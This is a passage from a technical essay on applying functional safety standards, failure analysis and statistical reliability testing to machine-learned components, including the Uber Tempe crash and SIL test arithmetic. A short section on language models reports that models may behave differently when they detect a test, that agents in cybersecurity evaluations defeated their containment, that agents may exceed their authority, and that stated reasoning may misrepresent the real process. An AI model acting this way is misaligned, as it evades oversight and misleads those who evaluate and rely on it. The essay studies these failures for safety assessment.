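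Annex A of ISO/IEC TR 5469 similarly assesses the techniques in IEC 61508-3 one by one, in 19 tables. Its assessment looks much more favourable, because most entries list the technique as applicable to AI as well. However, the annex covers only elements that developers can build and review under existing standards, which usually excludes deep networks. Its entries on trained models largely agree with Salay and colleagues. They list coding standards as applicable to software libraries but "very difficult" for models, and formal proof as hardly possible for a whole AI application.

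Some of the annex's assessments are hard to follow. For example, it calls stateless design, in which software keeps no memory of earlier inputs, inappropriate for AI but gives no reason. Yet a network that processes each image separately with fixed parameters is stateless.

### The "not recommended" entry

Table A.2 of IEC 61508-3, which covers software architecture, has a row on artificial intelligence. Readers could mistake it for advice against any AI in a safety function from SIL 2 upward.

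The row's full title is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". Part 7 of the standard describes the technique as using AI to forecast and correct faults and to support maintenance and supervision, with rules that may come directly from the specifications. In the robot cell, this would cover software that detects a failed camera and automatically selects a way to keep operating with the others. Braband and Schäbe, of the rail manufacturer Siemens Mobility and the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, argue that the row does not cover a network whose job is to detect people, because such a network is part of the control system's normal function and does not react to faults in that system.

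The wording supports them, and so does the neighbouring row on dynamic reconfiguration, which also concerns a system that changes itself after a fault. But Braband and Schäbe attribute both entries to the need for a predictable system, which also applies to learned functions. They argue that a network can be predictable in a statistical sense if engineers reserve part of the permitted failure rate for its errors. Whether anyone can measure those errors well enough is a question for statistical testing. According to Annex A, the row is under review for future editions of IEC 61508-3.

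Removing the row would leave all the other requirements of Part 3 in place. Ladkin (2025) wrote in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a July message to a system safety mailing list, that none of the people he knew who were working on the third edition saw any way for a deep neural network to fulfil Part 3. This is one specialist's account of unnamed colleagues, not a committee decision, but it is significant because these colleagues were helping to revise the standard and would have known of any planned change that made compliance possible. Ladkin added that many of them were instead working "feverishly" on ISO/IEC 22440, a separate document on how to use "encapsulated" deep networks in critical systems.

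## Why is failure analysis difficult for a learned model?

Safety standards also expect engineers to work out in advance how a system could fail, so that they can remove the causes or protect people from the effects. Using established methods, engineers trace a failure from a cause inside the system to an injury outside it. With a learned model, they can usually describe the injury and the wrong output that led to it, but they can rarely trace that output to a cause inside the model.

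### Four methods and one pedestrian detector

Take a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians. A camera films the road, a neural network marks the pedestrians in each picture, and an ordinary program, the planner, decides whether to brake. A driver sits at the wheel. Engineers have four common methods for analysing such a system:

| Method | Where analysts start | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
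| Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) | Each part or step | What the part does and how it can go wrong |
| Fault tree analysis | One unwanted event | Which combinations of smaller failures cause it, and how likely each one is |
| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | Each flow or signal | What the designers intended, so that a departure from it has a meaning |
| Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | The accident and the controllers that should prevent it | Who or what controls what, and with what feedback |

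*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), which applies FMEA and STPA to machine learning, describes FMEA as a divide-and-conquer method. It works well for the car's camera, where a dirty lens blurs the picture and a loose cable leaves the network with no picture. But the network consists of millions of fitted parameters, or *weights*, and the units that use them, or *neurons*. Suppose the analyst reaches weight number 4,000,017, which has the value 0.013. Its only conceivable failure mode is "wrong value", but nobody knows what the right value would be. A different value would make thousands of later sums slightly larger or smaller, and no one can tell by looking whether that would make the network miss a pedestrian.

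Salay and colleagues were less concerned about this in 2017. They argued that a fault in a network can only raise its error rate, so its one failure mode is a wrong output for some input. Since most failures of ordinary software take the same form, they concluded that the existing failure analysis applies. They are right about the network's external behavior. But a programmer who learns that the planner brakes late can search the code for the delay, whereas knowing that a network gives a wrong output doesn't tell its developers where to look for the cause.

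A fault tree for the car starts from "the car does not brake for a pedestrian". This happens if the camera, computer or brakes fail, or if the network misses the pedestrian. Engineers can find failure rates for the hardware. For the network, they would have to split the miss into smaller events with their own probabilities, but the obvious candidates, such as darkness, rain and a dark coat, are circumstances rather than faults. These also tend to occur together, so multiplying their probabilities would give the wrong answer.

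In a HAZOP study, a team applies guide words such as "no", "more", "late" and "other than" to each signal. Applied to the network's output, these words identify useful failures such as no box around a pedestrian, a box around a shadow, a box that appears half a second late, or a pedestrian marked as a bicycle. Applying them to a neuron produces phrases like "more activation than intended", which don't identify a failure because nobody intended any particular activation.

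STPA, which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is the most helpful of these methods because it doesn't require anything to have broken. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts model the controllers, actuators, sensors, human operators and surroundings, and then look for *unsafe control actions*. One such action here is that the planner does not brake when a pedestrian is in the car's path. The network might have reported no pedestrian, or reported one too late. Or the driver might be relying on the car to brake in an emergency that the designers had left to the driver, which an analyst who examined the car part by part could easily overlook. From the network's possible failures, the analyst can derive the constraint that it must report every pedestrian in time for the car to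 stop, but STPA doesn't reveal which pedestrians the network will fail to report.

### Why the causes stay hidden

The Bureau of Indian Standards lists five reasons why learned models are hard to verify, and all five also make failure analysis difficult. Three are familiar from the software requirements: the lack of a specification, behaviours that nobody can separate, and limited test coverage.

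The fourth reason is unpredictability. Engineers cannot predict a network's output for a new picture, even though it usually gives the same output when it processes the same picture again. The fifth is *drift*, in which real-world conditions come to differ from the training data. If electric scooters become popular after the developers have trained the network, their failure analysis goes out of date even though the network's weights have not changed.

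Learning theory does explain where errors come from, but only in general. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper from a group of mainly French aerospace, rail and car engineers, describe three errors that are intrinsic to learning. Call the ideal function f. The best function that this type of network could represent is h₁, the best one that the developers could get from their training data is h₂, and the one that the training algorithm actually finds is h₃. The distance between the ideal and the result can then be no greater than the three errors added together:

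distance(f, h₃) ≤ distance(f, h₁) + distance(h₁, h₂) + distance(h₂, h₃)

The first term on the right is the *approximation error*, which depends on the choice of model. The second is the *estimation error*, which arises because the training data are only a sample. The third is the *optimisation error*, which arises because the algorithm may not find the best solution. Developers can reduce these errors with a better model, more data or longer training. But each error measures how far apart two functions are overall, so someone who knew all three still couldn't tell whether the network misses people in wheelchairs.

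Errors also cluster on similar inputs, so a fault tree that treats them as independent can underestimate the probability of failure. Suppose the network misses a pedestrian in one frame out of ten, and the car fails to brake only after five misses in a row. If the misses were independent, the probability of five in a row would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If instead the network missed one pedestrian in ten in every frame and never missed the other nine, the error rate per frame would be the same, but the probability of five misses in a row would be one in ten. Real networks probably fall somewhere in between, because successive frames show the same person in the same clothes and similar lighting.

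*The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan et al., 2026) suggests monitoring a person detector by counting missed detections in successive frames. A run of, for example, five misses would oblige the developers to look for the root cause. The count only works if another source, such as a second sensor or a later review of the recording, shows that a person was there.

### Failure with nothing broken

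ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics and software, while ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency leads to a hazard only under a *triggering condition*, such as low sun on a wet road, that exposes the limits of the sensors or the model. Analysts therefore examine driving situations as well as components.

The two standards can treat the same hazard differently. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work for the chip maker Qualcomm, analysed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads, such as divided highways with clear lane markings. If the perception software wrongly classifies a road as suitable, drivers may let go where they still need to steer. Under ISO 26262, the team rated the hazard QM, the grade below ASIL A, because the driver remains responsible for the car. Under ISO 21448, they rated it S2 for severity and C2 for controllability,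 so they had to assess the remaining risk.

The example shows how one standard can miss a hazard that the other covers, but it doesn't measure how often the software misjudges a road. The team assumed that the remaining risk was too high and added a requirement for diverse sensing. They also drew a *cause tree*, which is similar to a fault tree, to show how a "latent learning problem" could contribute to the hazard. This term names the branch without explaining it, so a developer would still have to find out what the network had failed to learn.

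### The collision in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, counts it among his examples of AI in safety-related use. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed what the system had made of her:

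| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (by lidar, as are all those below) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
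| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and the investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car. The sensors had also detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision. Uber had limited how hard the system could brake (7 m/s²) and how quickly the braking could increase (5 m/s³), but even within those limits the car needed about 42 metres to stop.

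The software lost that time because, whenever an object's classification changed, it discarded the object's earlier positions and predicted its path afresh. It treated an "other" object as stationary, and it generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. Neither prediction matched a woman walking across the road. The system never classified her as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

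When the system finally detected an imminent collision, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The system did not alert the human operator when the delay began. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and had looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. After the delay, the system sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because its designers had not allowed it to brake hard when that would only make a crash less severe.

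Most of this chain consists of rules written by people, which established methods can handle. An FMEA row for "classification changes" would have led to "tracking history lost" and then to "crossing pedestrian predicted to stand still". An STPA study could have identified the one-second period when neither the software nor the unwarned operator was braking. Both problems are easy to point out in hindsight. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after its label changed and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it could not avoid a collision. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the revised software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This was Uber's own assessment of a crash that its engineers had already studied in detail.

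The labels are harder to explain. The missing allowance for jaywalkers helps explain the absence of "pedestrian", but not the switching between vehicle, bicycle and other. Uber's engineers could make the rest of the software tolerate the switching without knowing its cause. This is the encouraging part of the case for a safety engineer, because some protection does not depend on understanding the classifier.

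### What engineers can analyse

Even if nobody can list the failure modes of a weight, engineers can list those of the network's output. For the pedestrian detector, a short version might be:

| Output failure | Possible effect | Situations to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | The car does not brake | Dark clothing, people partly hidden |
| False pedestrian | The car brakes for nothing and another car hits it from behind | Reflections, posters of people |
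| Late detection | The car cannot stop in time | Someone stepping out from behind a van |
| Misplaced pedestrian | The car brakes too late or for someone on the pavement | Slopes, children, people sitting down |

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) suggests that analysts reason both forwards from a known type of insufficiency to the safety goal it could violate, much as in an FMEA, and backwards from failures found during validation. They can also start from an existing catalogue, such as Microsoft's *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), which covers both deliberate attacks on models and failures that happen without an attacker. Analysts can use a catalogue to check what to look for, but they have to test a particular network to estimate how often it will fail.

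Training can also be analysed, because each step has a purpose that somebody chose. The Bureau of Indian Standards recommends a *process FMEA*, in which the rows are steps such as collecting and labelling pictures. If labellers overlook partly hidden pedestrians, the network may learn to overlook them too, and a second person checking a sample of the labels could catch the mistake. The Bureau also proposes *fault models* (simplified descriptions of what can go wrong) for the data, the model, the learning process and the links between training and the wider safety work.

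In medicine, *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) applies a process FMEA to a simplified clinical workflow with AI support. It scores each failure for severity, for occurrence (from under 0.01% to over 5%) and for the chance that it goes undetected (from under 1 in 10,000 to over 1 in 5). The paper warns readers not to reuse its scores, because the workflow is generic. A local team would also have trouble assigning its own scores. For a pedestrian detector, the team may know that 1% of the labels are wrong, but to find out how many more pedestrians the network misses as a result, it would have to correct the labels, retrain the network and compare the two versions.

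Hardware faults are the only faults for which engineers can get an actual failure rate from the weights. A *soft error* is a bit in memory that flips without lasting damage, for example because a stray particle has hit the chip. Its effect depends heavily on which bit flips. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

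Testers measure the danger by *fault injection*. They deliberately flip a bit, run the test pictures, check whether the network misses anyone it found before, then restore the bit and repeat with another. If bits in this memory flipped at a total rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and 1% of flips made the network miss pedestrians, these soft errors would contribute 10⁻⁸ per hour to the function's PFH, its frequency of dangerous failures. The Bureau of Indian Standards reports that deep networks have proved fairly insensitive to soft errors, and that researchers can identify the few vulnerable parts of some networks.

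Fault injection works because testers can compare the damaged network with the same network before the damage. They have no such reference for checking whether the trained weights were right to begin with. A network that overlooks people in wheelchairs could therefore pass every fault injection test.

### Could interpretability supply the causes?

If interpretability research could fully explain how a model reaches its outputs, analysts could complete the unfinished branch of the fault tree. The Bureau of Indian Standards expects that developers could then assure learned models in much the same way as ordinary software. In some cases, a person can already extract part of what a model has learned and rewrite it as a conventional program. But the Bureau considers it impractical for now to require a sufficient explanation of every model that falls short of the existing standards.

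Engineers might suspect from a *heat map*, which highlights the parts of a network that contributed most to a decision, that a group of neurons responding to bicycle wheels lowers the score for "pedestrian". They could test this by switching those neurons off and rerunning the pictures of people pushing bicycles. If the misses disappeared, the engineers would have a cause, an effect and a triggering condition, which is most of an FMEA row. They would still need a rate, which would require measuring how often cars meet people pushing bicycles and how often the network then misses them.

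Even after finding one cause of a failure, analysts would not know how many others remained. The Bureau warns that an explanation drawn from a network's middle layers cannot by itself justify a claim of safe behaviour, because unexplained processes in other layers may invalidate it. Interpretability seems most useful here for suggesting hypotheses to test, but it does not provide a complete list of failure modes with rates.

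Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) caution in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that this reasoning can misrepresent the process that produced the conclusion. An analyst who copied it into the "cause" column of an FMEA could be recording a plausible explanation rather than the actual cause.

### Language models

A pedestrian detector's output can be wrong in only a few ways, but a language model can write almost anything, so its possible failures are too many to list individually. Pan and colleagues extend failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to such models by sorting failures into four levels. A model may produce a false statement (a component failure). An *agent*, which is a model that carries out tasks with software tools, may act on outdated information in its memory (a failure of the operating loop) or exceed its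 authority (a failure of conduct). Several agents may mislead each other, or the people in charge may fail to supervise them (a failure of the network or its governance).

False statements are a problem for FMEA because they are hard to detect. A simple check can detect a dead camera because it sends no picture, but an invented quotation looks like a real one. Pan and colleagues cite a Deloitte report for the Australian government that contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation, apparently generated by AI. They also cite Air Canada's chatbot, which gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares. A model's stated confidence is not a reliable sign of error, at least without careful calibration. The Bureau of Indian Standards similarly warns that classifiers often "fail silently" by giving wrong answers with high confidence. Pan and colleagues would count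 it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and refers the question to a person.

Wording is another difficulty. A language model should give consistent answers when somebody rephrases a question, just as the pedestrian detector should give the same answer when a picture shifts by one pixel. Pan and colleagues treat altered queries as a stress test, comparable to the accelerated tests in which engineers run hardware under harsh conditions. The comparison is imperfect because sentences have no scale of harshness like temperature. An engineer knows that 90 °C is harsher on a relay than 60 °C, but a polite synonym might cause a model more trouble than a string of typing errors.

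The model may also behave differently in tests than in service. A pressure trip cannot distinguish a test from a real rise in pressure, but the text used to test a language model can contain signs of a test, such as an implausibly neat scenario. If the model responds to those signs, analysts will record failures that differ from the ones in service. Test conditions can also distort the results. Pan and colleagues mention cybersecurity evaluations in which agents defeated their containment or affected real systems while their usual safeguards were reduced or switched off. These incidents show what the agents can do, but they are weak evidence of how often the same thing would happen in a fully safeguarded service.

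Sometimes no single component causes the failure. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Each part has done roughly what its designers expected. A part-by-part FMEA could miss this failure, while an STPA study that included the technician and the store of procedures would be more likely to find it.

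Adding more agents to check the first one may help less than it seems. If three independent agents each gave a wrong answer to one question in 100, all three would be wrong about once in a million questions. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so their error rates cannot be multiplied this way. In the worst case, all three agents get the same questions wrong and the combined error rate stays at one in 100.

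Incident reports cannot supply the missing rates, because they rarely include how many times people used the system without trouble. Pan and colleagues use the reports only to classify causes. They want developers to document every change to a model, its instructions or tools, and to retest whatever the change affects, since evidence about the old configuration may no longer apply.

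## Can testing show that a learned model meets a target failure rate?

Engineers can count a model's errors even if they cannot explain them. If a function responds correctly to enough demands in a row, the number of demands puts an upper limit on its probability of failure, regardless of how it works. SIL 1 requires relatively few demands, but the number grows tenfold with each level, and the calculation is valid only under conditions that a learned model partly meets.

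### How many demands without a failure

Suppose a function fails on each demand with probability p, and the outcome of one demand does not affect the next. The chance of n demands in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen such a run can rule out any value of p that would have made it very unlikely. If they take "very unlikely" to mean a chance of 5% or less, which gives them 95% confidence, they need:

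(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates this rule for the targets in IEC 61508. At 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6. The figures below are for 95% confidence and use the upper limit of each low-demand band, which is the least strict target for that level.

| SIL | PFDavg to stay below | Demands needed with no failure | Demands needed with one failure |
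|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 29 | 46 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 299 | 473 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

In high-demand or continuous operation, the same rule applies to hours of operation. Testers need about 300,000 hours (34 years) without a dangerous failure to show a PFH below 10⁻⁵, the upper limit of SIL 1. For SIL 4, they need 300 million hours (about 34,000 years). Running 1,000 copies at once could shorten the SIL 1 test to less than two weeks, but the SIL 4 test would still take 34 years.

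If a function fails during the test, the testers can still show that it meets the target, but they need more demands to do so. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* gives the general formula, in which the 3 grows with the number of failures and becomes 4.74 after one. If a function fails once in 2,995 demands, the testers can claim only that its failure probability is below about 0.0016, which is SIL 2. They need roughly 1,750 more demands without a failure to claim SIL 3. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call the number of tests needed after failures "astronomical", which seems too strong for a single failure at these levels. The extra demands only help if the developers leave the fault in place. If they retrain the network to remove it, they have a new network and must restart the count from zero.

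A function also has to be considerably better than its target to have a good chance of passing the zero-failure test. One that fails half as often as the target allows will pass only 22% of the time, and one that fails a tenth as often will pass 74%.

Take the camera unit that stops the robot arm, and suppose it needs SIL 2 and people enter its work area 20 times a day. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, adapt a criterion for such cases from IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for sensors that protect people from machinery:

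P > 1 − L/D

P is the probability that the output is safe, L is the upper limit on the PFH and D is the demand rate. With L at 10⁻⁶ per hour and D at 0.83 per hour, the unit may miss at most about one entry in 830,000, even if the hardware never fails. By the zero-failure rule, the testers need 2.5 million entries without a miss. That would take 340 years in the factory, or about 290 days on a test site where somebody walks in every ten seconds, day and night. This is expensive but possible, so the number of tests does not by itself rule out SIL 2.

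### What the calculation takes for granted

The test demands have to follow the *operational profile*, the probability distribution of the inputs that the unit will meet in use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the test and operational distributions be identical, not just similar. They describe software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives one particular input. Records of past operation would normally not contain that input. If a new application occasionally produces it, the software will fail each time, even though the old and new distributions differ only in that input.

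Small differences like this are common with cameras. Suppose the network misses four in ten crouching workers and nobody else. If people crouch on one entry in 1,000 at the test site and on one in 50 at the customer's plant, the same unit will miss people 20 times as often at the plant. The testers would have to know how often people crouch, carry boxes or wear reflective jackets at every site, and that these are the differences that affect whether the network detects them.

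The demands also have to be independent. Suppose ten employees share the 2.5 million staged entries, and the network cannot detect one person in 1,000, perhaps because of a mobility aid that never appeared in the training images. There is a 99% chance that it can detect all ten employees, in which case the test would record no misses, although the true miss rate is more than 800 times the permitted one. The test covers differences between only ten people, and ten people detected without a miss show only that the network overlooks fewer than 26% of people.

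Learned models do rather well on the condition that nothing left over from one demand may influence the next. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that Linux fails this condition because it deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up as a source of random numbers. A network with fixed parameters that processes each image separately carries nothing over from one image to the next. But the failure probability must also stay constant, and it changes whenever the developers retrain the network or the factory changes around it. Morikawa and Matsubara note that the *proven in use* route, by which standards accept a record of past operation as evidence, requires exactly the same software and processor chip throughout. A developer who relies on this route has to give up retraining, which is the usual way to improve a network.

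Finally, the testers have to notice every failure, so they need a way to know when a person was there that doesn't depend on the network. This is easy on the test site. In the factory, if the network misses someone while the arm is on the far side of the cell, nobody reports it because no one is hurt. Analog Devices lists unreported low-consequence failures among the problems with field records. If reviewers watch recordings and catch a random 90% of the misses, the testers need only 11% more entries to compensate. More entries won't help if the reviewers miss the same half-hidden workers as the network.

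Even when a test seems to satisfy all these conditions, its result can depend on something nobody thought to vary. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not use satellite positioning. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Networks can learn hidden dependencies from their data. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. A person detector that had learned to rely on a pale factory floor would pass tests on that floor no matter how many were run.

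### Why accuracy on a test set is not a PFDavg

Developers usually report *accuracy*, the share of test images that a model gets right. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test images show a person and the rest show an empty work area. A network that misses 20 of the people and makes no other mistakes has an accuracy of 99.8%. But the unit only has to stop the arm when someone is there, and in those cases it fails 20% of the time, which is too often even for SIL 1 in low-demand mode.

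If the network had found all 100 people, its accuracy would have been 100%. The zero-failure rule would still put the upper limit on its miss rate at about 3%, which is SIL 1, because only 100 images contained people. The 9,900 empty scenes test only for false alarms.

Accuracy can also make a network look worse than it is. A person who takes two seconds to cross the edge of the work area appears in about 50 frames of video, and the arm may stop in time even if the network misses several of them. Converting errors per image into failures per demand therefore requires knowing how the misses cluster, which accuracy does not measure.

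The average failure rate can be misleading because training tends to leave models worse at rare cases than at common ones. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital and then installed at a hospital with a very different mix of patients, where cases that used to be rare may be common. This problem especially affects safety functions, because the situations that require them are often rare. Annotation errors in the test set add to the problem, because when the annotator and the network both overlook a person, the test counts the network's answer as correct.

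The PFDavg also covers the rest of the chain, from the camera to the brake on the robot arm, so even a perfectly measured miss rate is only one term in it.

### The classic limits

Testing can show little at the strictest targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure would be about 10 billion hours. Engineers could expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure if they tested one copy, or 114 years if they tested 10,000.

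Some engineers hoped to avoid the wait with *reliability growth models*, which extrapolate from the faults that developers have already found and fixed. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six faults, and a straight line through the logarithms of these probabilities suggested that the program would reach the target after 23 faults. Nobody could have checked that prediction, because the last of those faults would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing.

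They allowed one exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes 16 days. They doubted that many real systems would qualify, because a slow system usually needs more time per input and somebody still has to check each answer. The robot cell with a visitor every ten seconds benefits from the same effect on a smaller scale.

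Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined tests, reliability growth models, models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. They concluded that combining these sources of evidence would let engineers demonstrate higher dependability, but not the very high levels that some systems require. The difficulty is that if engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, the odds that it will run for another n hours are about 50–50, according to Bloomfield and Rushby.

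Neither publication shows that testing is useless for a SIL. Butler and Finelli's target is stricter than SIL 4, and they reserve the word "ultrareliability" for failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, whereas SIL 1 and SIL 2 allow higher rates. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, cite both publications and conclude that any reasonable level of assurance for safety-critical AI requires some knowledge or control of its inner workings. That conclusion is reasonable for an aircraft but too strong for a SIL 1 function that needs 29 failure-free demands, provided that those demands are a fair sample. For Ladkin and Littlewood, the serious obstacles to relying on tests alone begin at SIL 2. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, takes a similar middle position, arguing that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least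 one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may therefore miss chances to reduce risk.

### Three ways to need fewer tests

Engineers usually know something about a system already. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, as Bloomfield and Rushby describe it, combines test results with the confidence that assessors already have. Suppose the assessors, after examining the design, are 95% confident it has no faults. If the system then runs for n hours without failing, they can expect it to run for another 10n hours without failing. The method is conservative because, for the 5% chance that the design has faults, it assumes whatever failure rate makes the prediction worst.

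In that worst case, the chance of a failure in the next 10n hours is 3.6%. But assessors who are 95% sure, before any test, that a system has no faults already believe that the chance of it ever failing because of one is at most 5%. Most of the reassurance therefore comes from examining the design, and assessors cannot get that reassurance for a learned model. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves consider the necessary understanding infeasible for machine learning. A network that gets some of its test images wrong certainly isn't free of faults, so assessors' prior confidence that it is faultless should be zero. They could instead start from a belief that its failure rate is below some limit, but they would need evidence for that belief.

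Bloomfield and Rushby combine the method with *bootstrapping*, in which each period of safe operation supports the next. An aircraft type might need assurance for a billion hours over its lifetime but for only 100,000 in its first year, when few are flying. With the tenfold gain, 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to start. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects that early users bear more risk, and accepts bootstrapping only when it begins from justified confidence in the design. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the early risk is tolerable as long as it always stays within the safety target. Frequent retraining makes bootstrapping harder for a learned model, because each new version makes the past record a weaker basis for prediction.

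*Partitioning* the input space means dividing the demands into classes and testing each class separately. Suppose 99% of the people who enter a work area are standing and 1% are crouching, and the permitted miss rate is one in 1,000. The testers could allow 0.0005 for standing people and 0.05 for crouching ones:

0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.001

By the zero-failure rule, the testers need about 6,000 standing people and 60 crouching ones, at 95% confidence for each class. This is twice the 3,000 tests they would need without classes, but it lets them adjust the estimate for other sites. If crouching people make up 10% of the entries at another plant, the same results give a limit of about 0.0055 there, and the testers can see that they need to test more crouching people. The method depends on choosing classes within which the network behaves the same way. If nobody knows what causes the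 network to fail, the testers can only guess at these classes, and they may count people with mobility aids as "standing".

Simulation could produce 2.5 million entries cheaply, with any mixture of clothing, posture and light, but the results would apply only to simulated pictures. The National Academies list the mismatch between simulated training data and the real world among the causes of lower performance after deployment, and the same mismatch weakens testing. If a small fraction of real entries contain something that the simulator cannot reproduce, the network might miss all of them. To show that this fraction is below one in 830,000, the testers would need 2.5 million real entries, the same number that simulation was meant to replace. A simulator is much more useful for finding failures than for proving that they are rare, because even one simulated worker that the network misses gives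 the developers a case to try in the real cell.

### Charging the model's errors to the hardware budget

Braband and Schäbe propose reserving part of each SIL's budget for random hardware failures for the model's measured errors. At SIL 1 in low-demand mode, the budget is a PFDavg of 0.1, which they split equally between the hardware and the algorithm, at 0.05 each.

Their example is a program that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement X. In each group, X follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The left group has the mean m and the standard deviation σ. The program answers "left" if X is no greater than a threshold z, and otherwise answers "right". If calling a left object "right" is the dangerous mistake, its probability is:

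α = 1 − Φ((z − m)/σ)

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The program has to learn m and σ from examples, so its values are slightly wrong. Braband and Schäbe therefore replace each one with the pessimistic end of its confidence range, and write γ for the probability that the true value is even worse. Two learned values add 2γ to the algorithm's share:

0.05 = α + 2γ, for example with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125

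If m and σ were known exactly, the threshold would have to lie 1.96 standard deviations above the mean. If the program has learned them from 100 left objects, using the pessimistic values raises the threshold to about 2.6 estimated standard deviations. With 10,000 objects, it is about 2.0. A program with fewer examples therefore needs a wider safety margin and will wrongly call more right objects "left".

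At SIL 4, half the budget is 0.00005. The formula still gives a threshold, but only because it assumes that the bell curve is accurate far out in its tail. To check directly that fewer than one left object in 20,000 lies beyond the threshold, the testers would need about 60,000 such objects with none beyond it, as the zero-failure rule requires. Braband and Schäbe admit that they assumed the true model. Their open challenge is the same problem with an unknown distribution and points in two dimensions, whereas one camera image can contain millions of pixel values.

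An orthodox safety engineer would object to giving a learned model a failure rate at all, because the network's misses are repeatable and therefore systematic, and IEC 61508 assigns no rate to systematic failures. Morikawa and Matsubara likewise read the current standards as ruling out a design with an explicit probability of failing its safety requirements.

Butler and Finelli, writing before deep learning, accept that software is either correct or incorrect for each input, but reply that its surroundings supply the inputs at random. Ladkin and Littlewood formalize this argument. For a program whose output depends only on its input d, they define a function that equals 1 if the output for d is correct and 0 if it is not. The function is deterministic, but if each d is drawn independently from the operational profile, the sequence of ones and zeros behaves like tosses of a biased coin, and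 the probability of a zero is the failure probability.

The reply establishes that a failure probability exists, but not that the errors behave like hardware failures. A worn relay has roughly the same failure rate in any plant with similar conditions, while a network's rate depends on both the particular network and its operational profile. Engineers can lower the risk from a relay by installing a second one, but a second copy of the network would add nothing. Braband and Schäbe also contrast AI with ordinary software, whose errors they regard as systematic, but the argument from random inputs applies equally to both. Ladkin and Littlewood think engineers should routinely demonstrate a failure rate for any software in a safety function, but know of very few cases where anyone has done so adequately. The budget is sound as long as nobody takes its label, "random failures", as a description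 of the errors.

Braband and Schäbe say that a developer using the proven-in-use route would need a record of 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1, ten times the 300,000 hours above. The formula is the same, but the target is stricter. According to Analog Devices, the table in IEC 61508 uses the strict end of each band, which for SIL 1 is 10⁻⁶ per hour instead of 10⁻⁵. One possible reason is that the software is only one element of the safety function and should account for no more than a tenth of the function's allowed failure rate. However, Braband and Schäbe's figure for SIL 4 is 300 million hours, which corresponds to the lenient end of that band. The strict end would give 3 billion hours.

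### Driverless miles

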